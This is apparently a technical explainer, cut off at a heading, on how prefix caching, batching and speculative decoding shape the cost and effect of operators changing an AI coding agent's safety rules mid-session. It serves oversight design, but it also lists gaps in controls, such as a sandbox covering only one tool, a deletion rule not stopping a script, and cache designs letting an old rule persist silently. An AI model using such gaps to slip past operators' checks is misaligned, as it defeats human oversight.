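# How caching, speculative decoding and batching affect safety changes made during a running AI agent session

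## What happens inside a long agent session, and where can someone intervene?

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Coding agents are among the most widely used. A developer might give one a failing test, and the agent reads files, edits them and reruns the test until it passes. A session is one continuous run of this kind. The operator is the company or developer who deploys the agent and sets its rules. The user who types the tasks may be someone else.

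Some sessions last long enough for the operator's rules to go out of date. For example, a software library may turn out to contain malware, or a customer may withdraw consent for the agent to read its files. The operator then needs to change the rules mid-session, preferably without losing the work already done. But the companies that run the models have optimized their servers for the usual case, in which the beginning of a session never changes. How much this conflicts with changing the rules depends on how a session works.

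### One coding agent, three requests

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so a separate program, called the harness, keeps the history and builds each request. The harness also runs the tools. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows Codex through a small job in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

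The first request contains definitions of the available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search) and the standing instructions. It then has a message specifying which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, a message giving the current directory, and finally the user's sentence. The server turns all of this into tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words. The model outputs an encrypted record of its reasoning and a request to run the shell command that prints the README.

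The harness runs that command, because the model can't, then adds the reasoning, the command and the file's contents to the end of the list and sends the entire list back as request two. Suppose the model now outputs an edit to the file. The harness makes the edit, appends the result and sends everything a third time. This time the model replies with an ordinary message about the diagram and no tool call, so the loop ends and the user gets control back. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, as the user in Bolin's example does, the harness appends the complaint and sends the whole list again as request four.

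Claude works the same way. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop that repeats as long as the model's response ends in a tool call, and states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

Each prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the one before. Since November 2026, developers have been able to avoid uploading that copy every time by using a beta feature described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The server stores the conversation, and the harness sends only new messages. The model's next output still depends on the whole conversation.

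In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. Tool results triggered 15 requests in the median session, at least 135 in one session out of ten, and more than 1,100 in one out of a hundred. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports a median of 42 model calls in public runs of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks. It is therefore fairly ordinary for a warning to have to arrive at request 60.

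The median session in *TraceLab* lasted about five minutes, while the longest tenth lasted roughly six hours or more. Waiting for the human accounted for 92% of all session time, so a session that has been open for hours has probably been idle for most of them. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found similar pauses in production systems, where sessions often sat for minutes to hours between steps with their state intact.

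### Where the rules sit, and whose rules they are

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the order of a prompt as tools, then system prompt, then messages. The top-level system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions. OpenAI's prompt begins with a system message that OpenAI controls, the tool definitions and the developer's instructions, followed by the conversation. In both cases, the rules and tools, which an operator is most likely to want to change, come before the entire conversation history.

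Every message also has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. Bolin lists OpenAI's roles, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. The assistant role marks the model's own earlier output. Anthropic has no separate developer role. Its system role carries the operator's authority, and its user role carries the end user's. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* states that system instructions take precedence when the two conflict.

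An operator can send a warning with or without operator authority, and can separately choose whether to put it at the start or end of the prompt. If the operator adds a security rule as a user message, it has the same authority as the end user's next message. Even the highest role doesn't guarantee compliance, because the model relies on training to decide how much weight to give each role label, and it can still get this wrong.

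### What the server does with each request

Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, but not on those after it. Each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token. When the model processes a later token, the layer compares that token with all the earlier keys and takes a weighted mix of the corresponding values.

The server handles a request in two stages. In prefill, the model computes keys and values for every token in the prompt, then produces the first new token. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and each one attends to everything before it. The server stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step.

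Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of the key-value cache in bytes as 2 × L × H × D × S × b, where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), D the dimension of each head, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per stored number. The formula includes a 2 because keys and values take up separate space. A model resembling the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with 80 layers, 8 heads, dimension 128 and two bytes per number, needs 320 KiB per token. A prompt of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 40 GiB, half the memory of an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip.

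Prefill and decoding have different hardware bottlenecks. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that prefill is typically limited by computation and that one long prompt can occupy a whole processor. Decoding does little arithmetic per step, but memory speed limits it because each step must reread the model's weights and the KV cache.

Agents load the two stages very unevenly. Zhu and colleagues found that the median request contained about 119,000 tokens of already processed history and 875 new tokens, and produced only 214 output tokens. A server that started from nothing each time would spend nearly all its computation reprocessing old text. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that, without reuse between turns, coding agents need about 21 times as many prefill tokens per generated token as chatbots do.

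Prefix caching removes most of that waste. The server keeps the KV cache from an earlier request and reuses it for the part of a new prompt that is identical from the first token on, so it doesn't have to prefill that part again. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* reports speeds for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one AMD processor. At those speeds, a 30,000-token prompt takes two to three seconds to prefill from scratch, while the roughly 350 tokens that a typical turn adds take less than a tenth of a second.

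Speculative decoding speeds up the generation stage by having a small draft model guess several tokens ahead. The large target model then checks the guesses together instead of producing each token in a separate step. Continuous batching reduces the hardware needed by decoding many users' requests together, so the server reads the model's weights once per step for all of them. Requests can join or leave the batch after each step instead of waiting for the slowest one to finish.

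### Five ways to intervene

On March 31, 2026, two versions of the JavaScript library axios pulled in a malicious dependency that downloaded further malware, according to *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), a bulletin from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Cisco Talos' *axois npm supply chain incident* (2026) adds that the bad versions were available for about three hours, and that developers download the library as many as 100 million times a week. If an operator heard of this while a coding agent was at request 60 of a web project, a rule that applied only to new sessions could easily come too late, given the three-hour window.

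The obvious response is to add or change an instruction, telling the agent not to install axios 1.14.1 or 0.30.4 and to roll back if either is present. The operator can put this in the system prompt at the front or append it to the end of the history. Anthropic gives a milder example of a late instruction: a requirement, added after dozens of turns, that the agent write all its database queries in a safer form.

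Wherever the new text goes, it has to wait for the next request, because the prompt of a request already under way is fixed. The wait is usually short. In *TraceLab*, the median request took 4.9 seconds to generate and its tools took a tenth of a second to run. In the slowest 1% of cases, the tools alone ran for more than three minutes, long enough for an installation to finish.

The operator might prefer to withdraw a tool or a permission, such as access to the shell until someone has checked the project. Anthropic's API lets an operator append a notice that removes a named tool from that point on. According to Anthropic's guide to caching, a Claude Code rule that denies a whole tool takes effect from the next request, even if the user adds it mid-turn. When permissions change, Codex appends a new permissions message with the developer role. This message informs the model of its new limits,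 and the sandbox, the restricted environment in which shell commands run, enforces them.

A more drastic step is to change the model itself. When a safety classifier (a separate model that screens for dangerous content) flags a request in certain categories, Claude Code automatically reruns the request on a fallback model and continues the session there. Someone who runs an open-weight model can make finer changes. They can load an adapter, a small set of extra weights, perhaps trained to make the agent more careful with unfamiliar packages. They can also use steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's intermediate results as it computes.

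Unlike these methods, which try to influence what the model will produce, filtering or stopping acts on output it is already producing. If an agent's work on laboratory software drifts into dangerous biology, a classifier can cut the response off, and the harness receives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Anthropic's release notes distinguish refusals that arrive before any output from refusals partway through. A refusal partway through is awkward in a chatbot because the user may have already read half the answer. It matters less in an agent session, where a half-written command does no harm as long as the harness waits for the whole response before running anything.

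Finally, the operator can block the action outside the model. The company's package server could refuse to supply the two axios versions, so the installation would fail regardless of what the model had read or ignored. Claude Code checks its narrower deny rules, such as one against the file-deletion command, when the model attempts a call. Since October 2026, administrators have also been able to switch off web fetching for an entire organisation. Agents in Anthropic's hosted service then get an error whenever they try to fetch a page.

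A block is probably the sturdiest of the five for a known bad package, but it covers only the routes that somebody has thought to guard. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool and not to tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits. Similarly, a rule against the deletion command does not stop a Python script from deleting files. When Anthropic's servers run web searches, several can take place within a single request, and the operator's harness cannot intervene between them.

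A mid-session change can require little computation or a lot, arrive late, or arrive but have no effect. The last case is the most worrying because the operator may believe the problem is solved. Which of these five interventions does efficient serving make computationally intensive, slow, unavailable or ineffective?

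## Why does changing an early instruction force the rest to be recomputed?

Of the five interventions, rewriting a rule near the start of the prompt conflicts most directly with prefix caching. Suppose an operator changes "may" to "cannot" in a rule about installing packages, at token 500 of a session that has grown to 119,000 tokens. The server has to process all the text after that word again, even though the text hasn't changed, because the keys and values stored for it also depend on the rule.

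### How one word reaches every later token

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector for the token, computes a key and a value from it, and outputs a new vector for the next layer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchKV*, write this out as an equation. In simplified form, a token's value in layer l is

V(l) = W(l) × h(l − 1)

where h(l − 1) is the token's vector from the layer below and W(l) is a fixed matrix of weights. The key has the same form, plus a rotation that encodes the token's position.

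In the first layer, h(0) for "install" is only the token's embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs, so the first-layer value of "install" is the same under either rule. But attention in the first layer mixes the values of earlier tokens, including "may" or "cannot", into the vector for "install". The second layer takes that mixed vector as input, so from the second layer on, the key and value of "install" depend on the rule. Later tokens attend to both "install" and the rule itself, and the rule's influence spreads further with each layer.

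If the new rule is longer than the old one, it also moves every later token to a new position. Yang and colleagues show that a server can correct for this exactly by rotating the stored keys. No similar formula exists for removing the old rule's influence on the later tokens' stored keys and values.

They also measured how much stored values differ from freshly computed ones after someone edits the middle of a prompt, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. In three models, similarity was 0.68 to 0.75 for text just after the edit and rose to 0.97 to 0.99 by the end of the prompt, so the effect shrank with distance but did not disappear. The prompts were question-answering tasks, and changing a rule meant to govern a whole session could plausibly affect text further from the edit.

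The error from reusing an old cache also builds up from layer to layer. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on caches from a different version of the model. At layer 37, substituting only that layer's old cache changed the layer's output by a median of 0.019, while substituting the input from earlier layers, which had already used old caches, changed it by 0.473. Most of the error therefore came from earlier layers, and repairing a single layer would not remove it.

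Changing a word doesn't affect the tokens before it, because they can't attend to it. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, measured exactly zero deviation in those tokens' keys and values. The cache is therefore safe to reuse up to the point of change. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, compared a model that loaded a stored prefix with one that processed the same text from scratch, and all 24 generated tokens matched. Adding a message at the end takes little computation because nothing already in the history can attend to it.

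A server could still reuse the cached values for the later text, but *CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can fail. Two passages, one listing Lionel Messi's World Cup goals and the other Cristiano Ronaldo's, were cached separately and then joined with their positions corrected. When asked how many more goals Messi had scored, the model rambled and failed to answer correctly, although it answered correctly after an ordinary prefill. The second passage's cached values contained no information from the first, whereas in an agent session with a changed rule, the history's cached values would contain information from the old rule.

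### How the server finds the change

Servers avoid this error by reusing a stored piece of cache only if everything before it matches. The open-source server vLLM splits a prompt into blocks, of 16 tokens each according to *Fairway* (2026). It gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. *ObjectCache* (2026) gives the general recipe:

H(i) = Hash(H(i − 1), tokens in block i)

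Each hash includes the previous one, so it identifies the whole prompt up to that point. Here is a prompt split into four blocks of four words, with one token per word. The two-character hashes are made up.

| Block | Old prompt | New prompt | Old hash | New hash | Server's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask before deleting files | Ask before deleting files | 3a | 3a | reuse |
| 2 | You may install packages | You cannot install packages | 7f | d4 | recompute |
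| 3 | Please update the project | Please update the project | c2 | 08 | recompute |
| 4 | Reading the package list | Reading the package list | 91 | 5e | recompute |

Blocks 3 and 4 have the same words in both prompts but different hashes, so the server finds no match for them. The server could have reused the first three blocks if the changed word had been in block 4, and none if it had been in block 1.

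vLLM caches only full blocks, so it has to recompute block 2 from its first word, "You", even though that word didn't change. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives a similar example with four-token blocks, in which two prompts share their first ten tokens and the server reuses eight. With real 16-token blocks, a change at token 500 falls in block 32, so the server reuses 496 tokens and recomputes about 118,500.

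SGLang, another open-source server, uses a radix tree, in which each branch holds a run of tokens and their keys and values. As *SGLang* (2023) describes, a new request follows the tree from the root for as long as its tokens match. In the toy example, the old and new prompts share a branch reading "Ask before deleting files You". The tree then splits into one branch that continues "may install packages" and another that continues "cannot install packages". The original design worked in units of one token, so here it would reuse one more word than vLLM does. "Please update the project" would appear on both branches, with different keys and values on each.

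Some newer models combine ordinary attention with recurrent layers, which, instead of a long list of keys and values, keep a running state that each token updates. *WavePP* (2026) explains that a server generally can't recover an earlier state from a later one, so it saves snapshots at selected points. When the prompt stops matching the cache, the server has to restart from the last snapshot before the change. *FrontierReplay* (2026) examined caches with snapshots every 528 tokens for a Qwen model and every 1,568 for a Falcon model. The coarse spacing wasted 2–8% of the reusable tokens for Qwen and 6–20% for Falcon. If the change is near the start of a long session, this adds little, because almost everything has to be recomputed anyway.

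Hosted services use breakpoints to mark the end of each prefix they will store. Anthropic allows up to four per request and writes a cache entry only at those points. On the next request, its servers look for an entry at the new breakpoint, then step backwards through at most 20 positions (a position is roughly one piece of a message). OpenAI also searches backwards for the longest stored prefix. On its newer models, it automatically places a breakpoint at the end of the latest eligible message.

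After an early change, a hosted service can reuse the cache only up to the last stored breakpoint before the changed word, which may be much earlier. If the change is at token 500, nothing can be reused, because the shortest prefix Anthropic will cache is 512 tokens on its newest models, and OpenAI's minimum is 1,024. An operator who expects to revise the rules can put a breakpoint between the tool definitions and the system prompt. The service can then reuse the tool definitions, but it still has to recompute the history, which is usually far longer.

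A change can break the match even if it doesn't look like an edit. For example, turning web search on or off in Anthropic's API alters the system prompt. A miss can also occur when nothing earlier has changed, if a single turn adds so many pieces that the previous breakpoint falls outside the 20 positions.

### Why recomputing a long history is slow

Prefill work grows faster than the length of the prompt. The work of multiplying by weight matrices is proportional to the number of tokens, but attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the length. Zhang ran a small model on a laptop and found that prefill took 0.67 seconds for a 255-token prompt and 14.71 seconds for a 3,774-token prompt, which is about 22 times as long for a prompt about 15 times the length. Continuing from a stored cache of the longer prompt took 0.3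 seconds.

*Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) found that a quadratic curve fitted latency almost perfectly for uncached agent prompts longer than about 10,000 tokens. With prefix caching, the wait for the first token was nearly constant in later turns.

At the median request sizes that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the server processes 875 tokens after a cache hit and 119,875 after a miss. A miss therefore requires 137 times as much matrix work and about 69 times as many attention comparisons.

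How long this takes depends on the hardware. *Speculative Pre-Positioning* (2026) measured a prefill time of 0.843 milliseconds per token for a compressed model of about 70 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100. At that rate, 119,000 tokens would take about 100 seconds, and probably longer because the attention work per token grows with the length of the context. A hosted service can finish sooner by splitting the job across several processors. Even so, a long prefill may delay a rule that should have applied at the next step.

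Full rebuilds are uncommon in normal use. *TokTier* (2026) reports that 1.0–3.6% of agents' model calls have no cached prefix, usually because the session has just started, its history was shortened or it moved to another machine. Editing an early rule forces a full rebuild on a call that would otherwise have reused the cache.

### Why caches don't last

Keys and values take up far more room than the text they come from. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and it stores each number in two bytes. The formula from the previous section gives

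2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

or 144 KiB per token. A 100,000-token history therefore needs about 14.7 GB, while its text would fit in about half a megabyte. Chatterjee (2026), in *PACE*, puts the cache for a million-token session at 147 GB.

A server's memory limits how many sessions it can keep cached. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Qwen3-8B had a 59 GB cache, enough for about 18 of the paper's test sessions at their average length. Active requests use the same memory, so when space runs short, the server discards the cached text that has gone unused the longest. An agent waiting for a slow tool or for its user to reply can therefore lose its cache to busier sessions.

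Caches also tend to stay on the machine that computed them, partly because they are large. OpenAI keeps cached states on individual machines and chooses a machine partly by hashing the first tokens of the prompt, including any tool definitions. Traffic above about 15 requests a minute can overflow to other machines that lack the cache. According to OpenAI, keeping a session open doesn't guarantee a cache hit. Keeping caches in place is partly an engineering choice, since *Observation, Not Prediction* found that copying them between processors added fairly little overhead for agents' workloads.

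Providers also set time limits on stored values. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default, renewed at each use, or for one hour at a higher price. The time is counted from the start of a request, so a response that takes four minutes leaves about one minute to start the next request. For OpenAI's newer models, the minimum lifetime is 30 minutes, or 12 hours for a higher fee, but a request made within that time may still not reuse the stored values.

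People often pause longer than this. *TokTier* found that about 55% of human pauses in Claude Code and 42% in Codex exceeded five minutes. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected, cache misses began to appear after five minutes of idleness, and almost every request missed after an hour. When a user typed something new in Claude Code, only 1.7% of the tokens the server had to process afresh were new. The rest were history that had dropped out of the cache.

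An operator can rewrite the system prompt with almost no added computation after a session has been idle for several hours, because the next request will almost certainly trigger a full prefill anyway. The same edit adds a lot of computation in the middle of a rapid series of tool calls, which is also when an urgent warning is most likely to be needed.

Changing the prompts of many sessions at once also risks a lasting slowdown. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* found that a few minutes of extra traffic could leave a server stuck in a slow state. Slower responses kept more sessions open, their caches no longer fitted in memory, and each returning session needed another full prefill. In 9 of 12 paired tests, the server with the extra traffic never recovered during the run, while the matching server without it kept working normally. Emptying the cache and interrupting active requests, with no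 extra traffic, had the same effect in one of five vLLM runs. SGLang recovered from emptying its cache in all three runs. The experiments didn't include a policy change, but rewriting the start of every live prompt would also cause cache misses in all those sessions at once. Staggering such a change would be prudent unless the danger is immediate.

### Why the old rule doesn't linger in the cache

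Caches are known for serving outdated material. A web browser can show yesterday's version of a page because it looks the page up by its address, which stays the same when the page changes. It would be alarming if an operator banned a package and the server kept applying the old policy from its cache.

Exact-match prefix caching keeps the model from silently working from the old policy's keys and values, because the lookup depends on the text itself. In the toy example, the server may still hold the block containing "You may install packages", but a request containing "You cannot install packages" produces a different hash and can't retrieve it. Only a request that still carries the old rule can use the old block, which remains until the server discards it. Once the new rule is in the prompt, the danger from the cache is therefore extra computation and delay.

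This protection depends on the hash covering everything that affects the computation. vLLM's token list represents each image as a row of identical placeholders, so two different images could look the same. vLLM therefore adds a hash of the image and the identity of any adapter in use. Changing the model's weights makes old entries wrong even if the text is identical, which is why Claude Code has a separate cache for each model. Two different prompts could in theory produce the same hash. vLLM now defaults to SHA-256, which makes the risk negligible, but it also offers faster hashes with a higher theoretical risk.

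The new rule also has to reach the server. If the harness keeps sending an old copy of the instructions, the cache will match that copy and the model will continue without the new rule.

Servers that identify a session by a handle, such as a session number, don't have this protection. In Chatterjee's PACE, each step sends only the new messages, and the server appends them to the keys and values it already holds. If an operator edited the system prompt in their own copy of the conversation, this design would not send the edit to the server. Systems that edit the cache in place can also lose the protection. *Leyline* (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, 2026) proposes a system that, by default, replaces a passage but deliberately keeps later values that it computed from the old one. In either case, the old rule could keep influencing the agent without a cache miss, a delay or an error message to alert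 the operator.

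## How much does a mid-session policy change cost?

Anthropic and OpenAI charge much less for prompt tokens that the server reuses from its cache (cache reads) than for tokens it has to process and store (cache writes). Editing a rule that appears near the start of a session's history means that almost the whole history is billed as writes instead of reads.

Suppose a coding session has reached 200,000 tokens and the operator wants to add a 300-token rule, such as the axios ban with rollback instructions. The operator could put it in the top-level system prompt or at the end of the history.

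### One rule in a 200,000-token session

For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million for cache writes that last five minutes, and $0.20 per million for cache reads. If the operator edits the system prompt, the next request costs

200,300 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $1.00

If the operator appends the rule, only the rule itself is new:

(200,000 × $0.20 + 300 × $5) / 1,000,000 = $0.04

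Both sums leave out the model's output and the results of the agent's latest step, which cost the same either way. The table repeats the calculation with list prices from early December 2026, including those in OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The price of Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, comes from Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Model | Write, per million tokens | Read, per million tokens | Edit the system prompt | Append the rule | Write price ÷ read price |
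|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $0.04 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $12.50 | $0.25 | $2.50 | $0.05 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $2.00 | $0.04 | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $10.00 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $0.08 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.50 | $1.00 | $2.50 | $0.20 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.50 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.02 | 25 |

When the rule is short compared with the history, the edit costs more than the appended rule by roughly the ratio in the last column. The extra amount in dollars is

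tokens after the change × (write price − read price)

which for Opus 5.5 is 200,000 × $4.80 per million, or $0.96. If 20,000 tokens of tool definitions came first and had their own breakpoint, the edit would cost about 10 cents less.

Each edit costs more when the operator chooses longer cache storage. Anthropic's one-hour cache writes cost twice the ordinary input price, so the same edit costs $1.60 on Opus 5.5 and $3.20 on Fable 5.2. With OpenAI's 12-hour cache writes, it costs $4.00 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

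On Opus 5.5, the cost of an edit grows in proportion to session length and would be about $5 at a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model's input and cache rates double for the whole request once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so an edit at 300,000 tokens would cost $7.50, compared with $0.60 for appending.

At Opus 5.5 prices, a cache miss at the median request size in *TraceLab* costs about 21 times as much as a hit, but it takes far more than 21 times the computation.

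### Why cheaper reads make an edit look worse

In June 2026, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5 at $12.50 for cache writes and $1 for cache reads, a ratio of 12.5. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the write price and cut the read price to $0.25, which raised the ratio to 50. The edit in the example cost $2.50 on both models, but the price of appending the rule fell from $0.20 to $0.05, so the edit went from 12 to 47 times as expensive as appending. Anthropic then lowered both prices by a fifth for Fable 5.2, which left the ratio at 50.

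A high ratio can therefore mean that ordinary requests have become cheap, but it still affects how the cost of an edit compares with the rest of the bill. Suppose the session reached 200,000 tokens in 200 requests, each adding 1,000 tokens to the history and producing 200 tokens of output. These figures are close to the medians in *TraceLab*. Over the whole session, the model reads 19.9 million tokens from the cache, because every request rereads the history so far.

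On Opus 5.5, those reads cost $3.98, the writes $1.00 and the output $0.80, for a total of $5.78. One edit at the end adds $0.96, or 17%. On Fable 5, the session would have cost $24.40 and the edit would have added 9%. On Fable 5.2, the session costs $7.58 and the edit adds 26%.

*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 cost between $5.35 and $19.00 per task on the 50 hardest problems in the coding benchmark FrontierCode, depending on the model's effort setting. If one of those tasks had reached 200,000 tokens, a late edit would have added $2.30, or roughly an eighth to two fifths of the task's cost.

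### Losing the cache once and losing it every time

In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) report the most direct experiment on the value of caching for agents. They ran GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as research agents on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level questions that agents answer by searching the web repeatedly. Each agent had a 10,000-token system prompt, and each model ran 40 sessions under each of four conditions.

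In the baseline condition, the researchers put a fresh random identifier at the very start of the system prompt on every request, so nothing ever matched the cache. They compared this with three strategies:

- caching the full context
- caching only the system prompt, with the random identifier placed at its end
- caching the system prompt but breaking the match after each tool result

All three strategies reduced costs for every model. The savings were 79–81% for GPT-5.2, 78–79% for Sonnet 4.5, 46–48% for GPT-4o and 28–41% for Gemini. Some of this variation comes from pricing, because cached tokens cost half as much as ordinary ones for GPT-4o at the time and a tenth as much for the other models.

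The effect on speed was smaller and less consistent. With the best strategy for each model, the time to the first token fell by 31% for GPT-4o, 23% for Sonnet 4.5, 13% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for Gemini. Caching the full context made GPT-4o about 9% slower than no caching at all. Lumer and colleagues suggest that the server spent time storing tool results that it would not reuse, but caching the full context did not slow Sonnet 4.5.

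The baseline represents an operator who changes the start of the prompt on every request, for instance by keeping a live risk score there. For GPT-5.2, an 80% saving from caching means that this habit makes a session five times as expensive. A single edit adds much less. In a session of 40 similar-sized requests where caching cuts the bill to a fifth, losing the cache once adds about 10% to the bill.

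The experiment used January 2026 prices, with a ratio of 10 for GPT-5.2 and 12.5 for Sonnet 4.5. Current ratios are mostly 25 or 50, so the relative penalty is now higher. Coding agents also carry far more history than the research agents in the experiment. Caching only the system prompt worked nearly as well as caching everything in the experiment because the system prompt made up so much of the input. In a session with 119,000 tokens of history, that strategy would lose most of the saving.

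With a 50,000-token prompt, the saving rose to 89% for GPT-5.2, whose cost fell from $0.253 to $0.029, and to 88% for Sonnet 4.5.

### How long the agent waits

At the same 50,000 tokens, GPT-4o took 4.3 seconds to produce its first token without caching and 1.7 seconds with it, so a cache miss added 2.6 seconds. If the delay grew in proportion to length, a miss on a similar service would add about 10 seconds at 200,000 tokens. The delay could well be longer, since attention computation grows faster than length. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2025) gives latency reductions of up to 85%, which implies that a miss can take nearly seven times as long as a hit.

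Measurements of hosted models at 100,000 tokens or more are scarce. At the single-H100 speed from *Speculative Pre-Positioning*, a self-hosted model would take nearly three minutes to prefill 200,000 tokens, which is a rough upper figure. A reasonable guess for the example is ten seconds to a few minutes, depending mostly on how many processors share the work.

This wait happens once, and the agent starts no new actions during it because the harness has no tool call to run until the model responds. A slow prefill therefore gives the agent little extra opportunity to break the new rule. The delay matters more when the rule requires a repair. If the malicious axios version is already installed, the malware can keep running while the server processes the history.

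The harness can sometimes hide the wait by caching the edited prompt early. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept a request that loads a prompt into the cache without generating output. The harness could send this request while a long test suite is running, then send the real request when the tests finish. The operator still pays $1.00 for the cache write, plus $0.04 to read the prompt back from the cache. Most tool calls finish too quickly for this, so it helps mainly when a tool is slow or the user is idle.

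Appending the rule doesn't guarantee a fast response either. OpenAI may charge the read price even when the server has to recompute the stored values, so an operator could pay $0.08 on GPT-6.2 Astra and occasionally wait as long as they would have after editing the start.

### Ten thousand sessions at once

If an operator has 10,000 sessions at 200,000 tokens each, editing every system prompt to add a one-sentence rule costs about $10,000 on Opus 5.5, compared with about $400 for appending the rule. The edit costs about $20,000 on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. For comparison, the sessions themselves would have cost about $58,000 on Opus 5.5 under the earlier assumptions.

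The immediate bill would probably be lower for sessions with human users. If they were idle as often as those in *TraceLab*, perhaps 800 of the 10,000 would be working at any given moment. Those 800 would miss the cache within seconds and add about $770 on Opus 5.5. The others would add to the bill only when their users returned, and by then many of their caches would have expired anyway. A fleet of agents working without human users would not get this reduction.

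The computing load is more of a concern than the price. Ten thousand full prefills total two billion tokens. At the H100 speed above, they would take at least 470 processor-hours, or about half an hour on 1,000 processors doing nothing else. A company that runs its own model would have to find this capacity while serving its normal traffic. The slowdown might outlast the prefills, as in the experiments in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*.

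Hosted services can impose rate limits on how many tokens a customer sends per minute. Anthropic doesn't count cache hits towards the limit, so an operator's fleet may send far more total input than the limit allows. After a fleet-wide edit, the whole history of every session counts because it no longer hits the cache. With a hypothetical limit of 10 million tokens per minute, processing two billion tokens would take more than three hours.

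An agent stalls when its request exceeds the rate limit, which is safe if the new rule forbids an action but bad if it requires a rollback. OpenAI already counts cached tokens towards the limit, so a policy edit doesn't change the total much there.

### When an edit costs almost nothing extra

The extra cost depends on how much text follows the change, so an edit made early in a session is cheap. At 10,000 tokens, the edit adds about 5 cents on Opus 5.5.

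Once the cache has expired, an edit costs nothing extra. If the user of the 200,000-token session comes back after lunch, the next request costs $1.00 whether the operator has edited the system prompt, appended a rule or changed nothing. Claude Code takes cache expiry into account when a user switches models from the terminal. According to Anthropic, it may show a confirmation prompt while the cache is still warm, but it switches without one after the cache expires.

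A harness could use the same check to delay a minor policy edit until the cache next expires. With the default five-minute lifetime, the edit would often take effect the next time the user pauses. But it might wait for hours during a long run of tool calls, so the method suits minor cleanup and shouldn't be used for urgent changes such as a malware warning.

Other events, such as moving the session to another model, also force a cache rebuild, so an edit made at the same time adds almost no extra computation. Martin similarly recommends that developers change the model when something else, such as compaction, is about to break the cache.

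Making several edits together costs no more than making only the one nearest the start of the prompt, because that edit's position determines the cost. An operator with five pending changes to the system prompt should make them in a single request.

Reversing a temporary edit can also require little reprocessing. If the operator restores the exact original system prompt while its cache entry still exists, the server can reuse the old history and process only what the agent has added since. Claude Code can reuse its cache this way when a user enables a plugin and then disables it in the same session. In Anthropic's API, if the harness has since added many pieces to the history, it may need to put a breakpoint at the old endpoint so that the 20-position search finds it.

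### Emergencies, frequent updates and per-turn warnings

An operator can afford to edit the system prompt in a rare emergency. A dollar or two per session is small compared with the damage a compromised package can do, and even $20,000 for 10,000 sessions on an expensive model is modest for a serious security incident. Server load and rate limits are better reasons than cost to hesitate.

Frequent edits are harder to justify. If the operator rewrites the system prompt every ten requests during the 200-request session on Opus 5.5, the 20 edits add about $10 to a session that would otherwise cost $5.78. Grouping the edits or waiting for the cache to expire would save much of that $10, and appending the updates instead would save nearly all of it.

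A warning that changes on every turn is too expensive to put at the start of the prompt. The server would have to process 20.1 million tokens over the session, which would cost about $81 with caching turned off. Leaving caching on would raise the cost to about $101, because the operator would pay to store prompts that no later request could match.

The same warning is affordable at the end of the prompt. If the harness appends the 300-token warning to every request and keeps every copy, it adds about $1.50 and 60,000 tokens of mostly repeated text to the session. If the harness instead places the warning after the last cache breakpoint and drops it from the following request, the server never caches it. The operator pays the ordinary input price for 300 tokens each time, or 24 cents for all 200 requests.

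## How do deployed systems add a rule or warning without editing the start?

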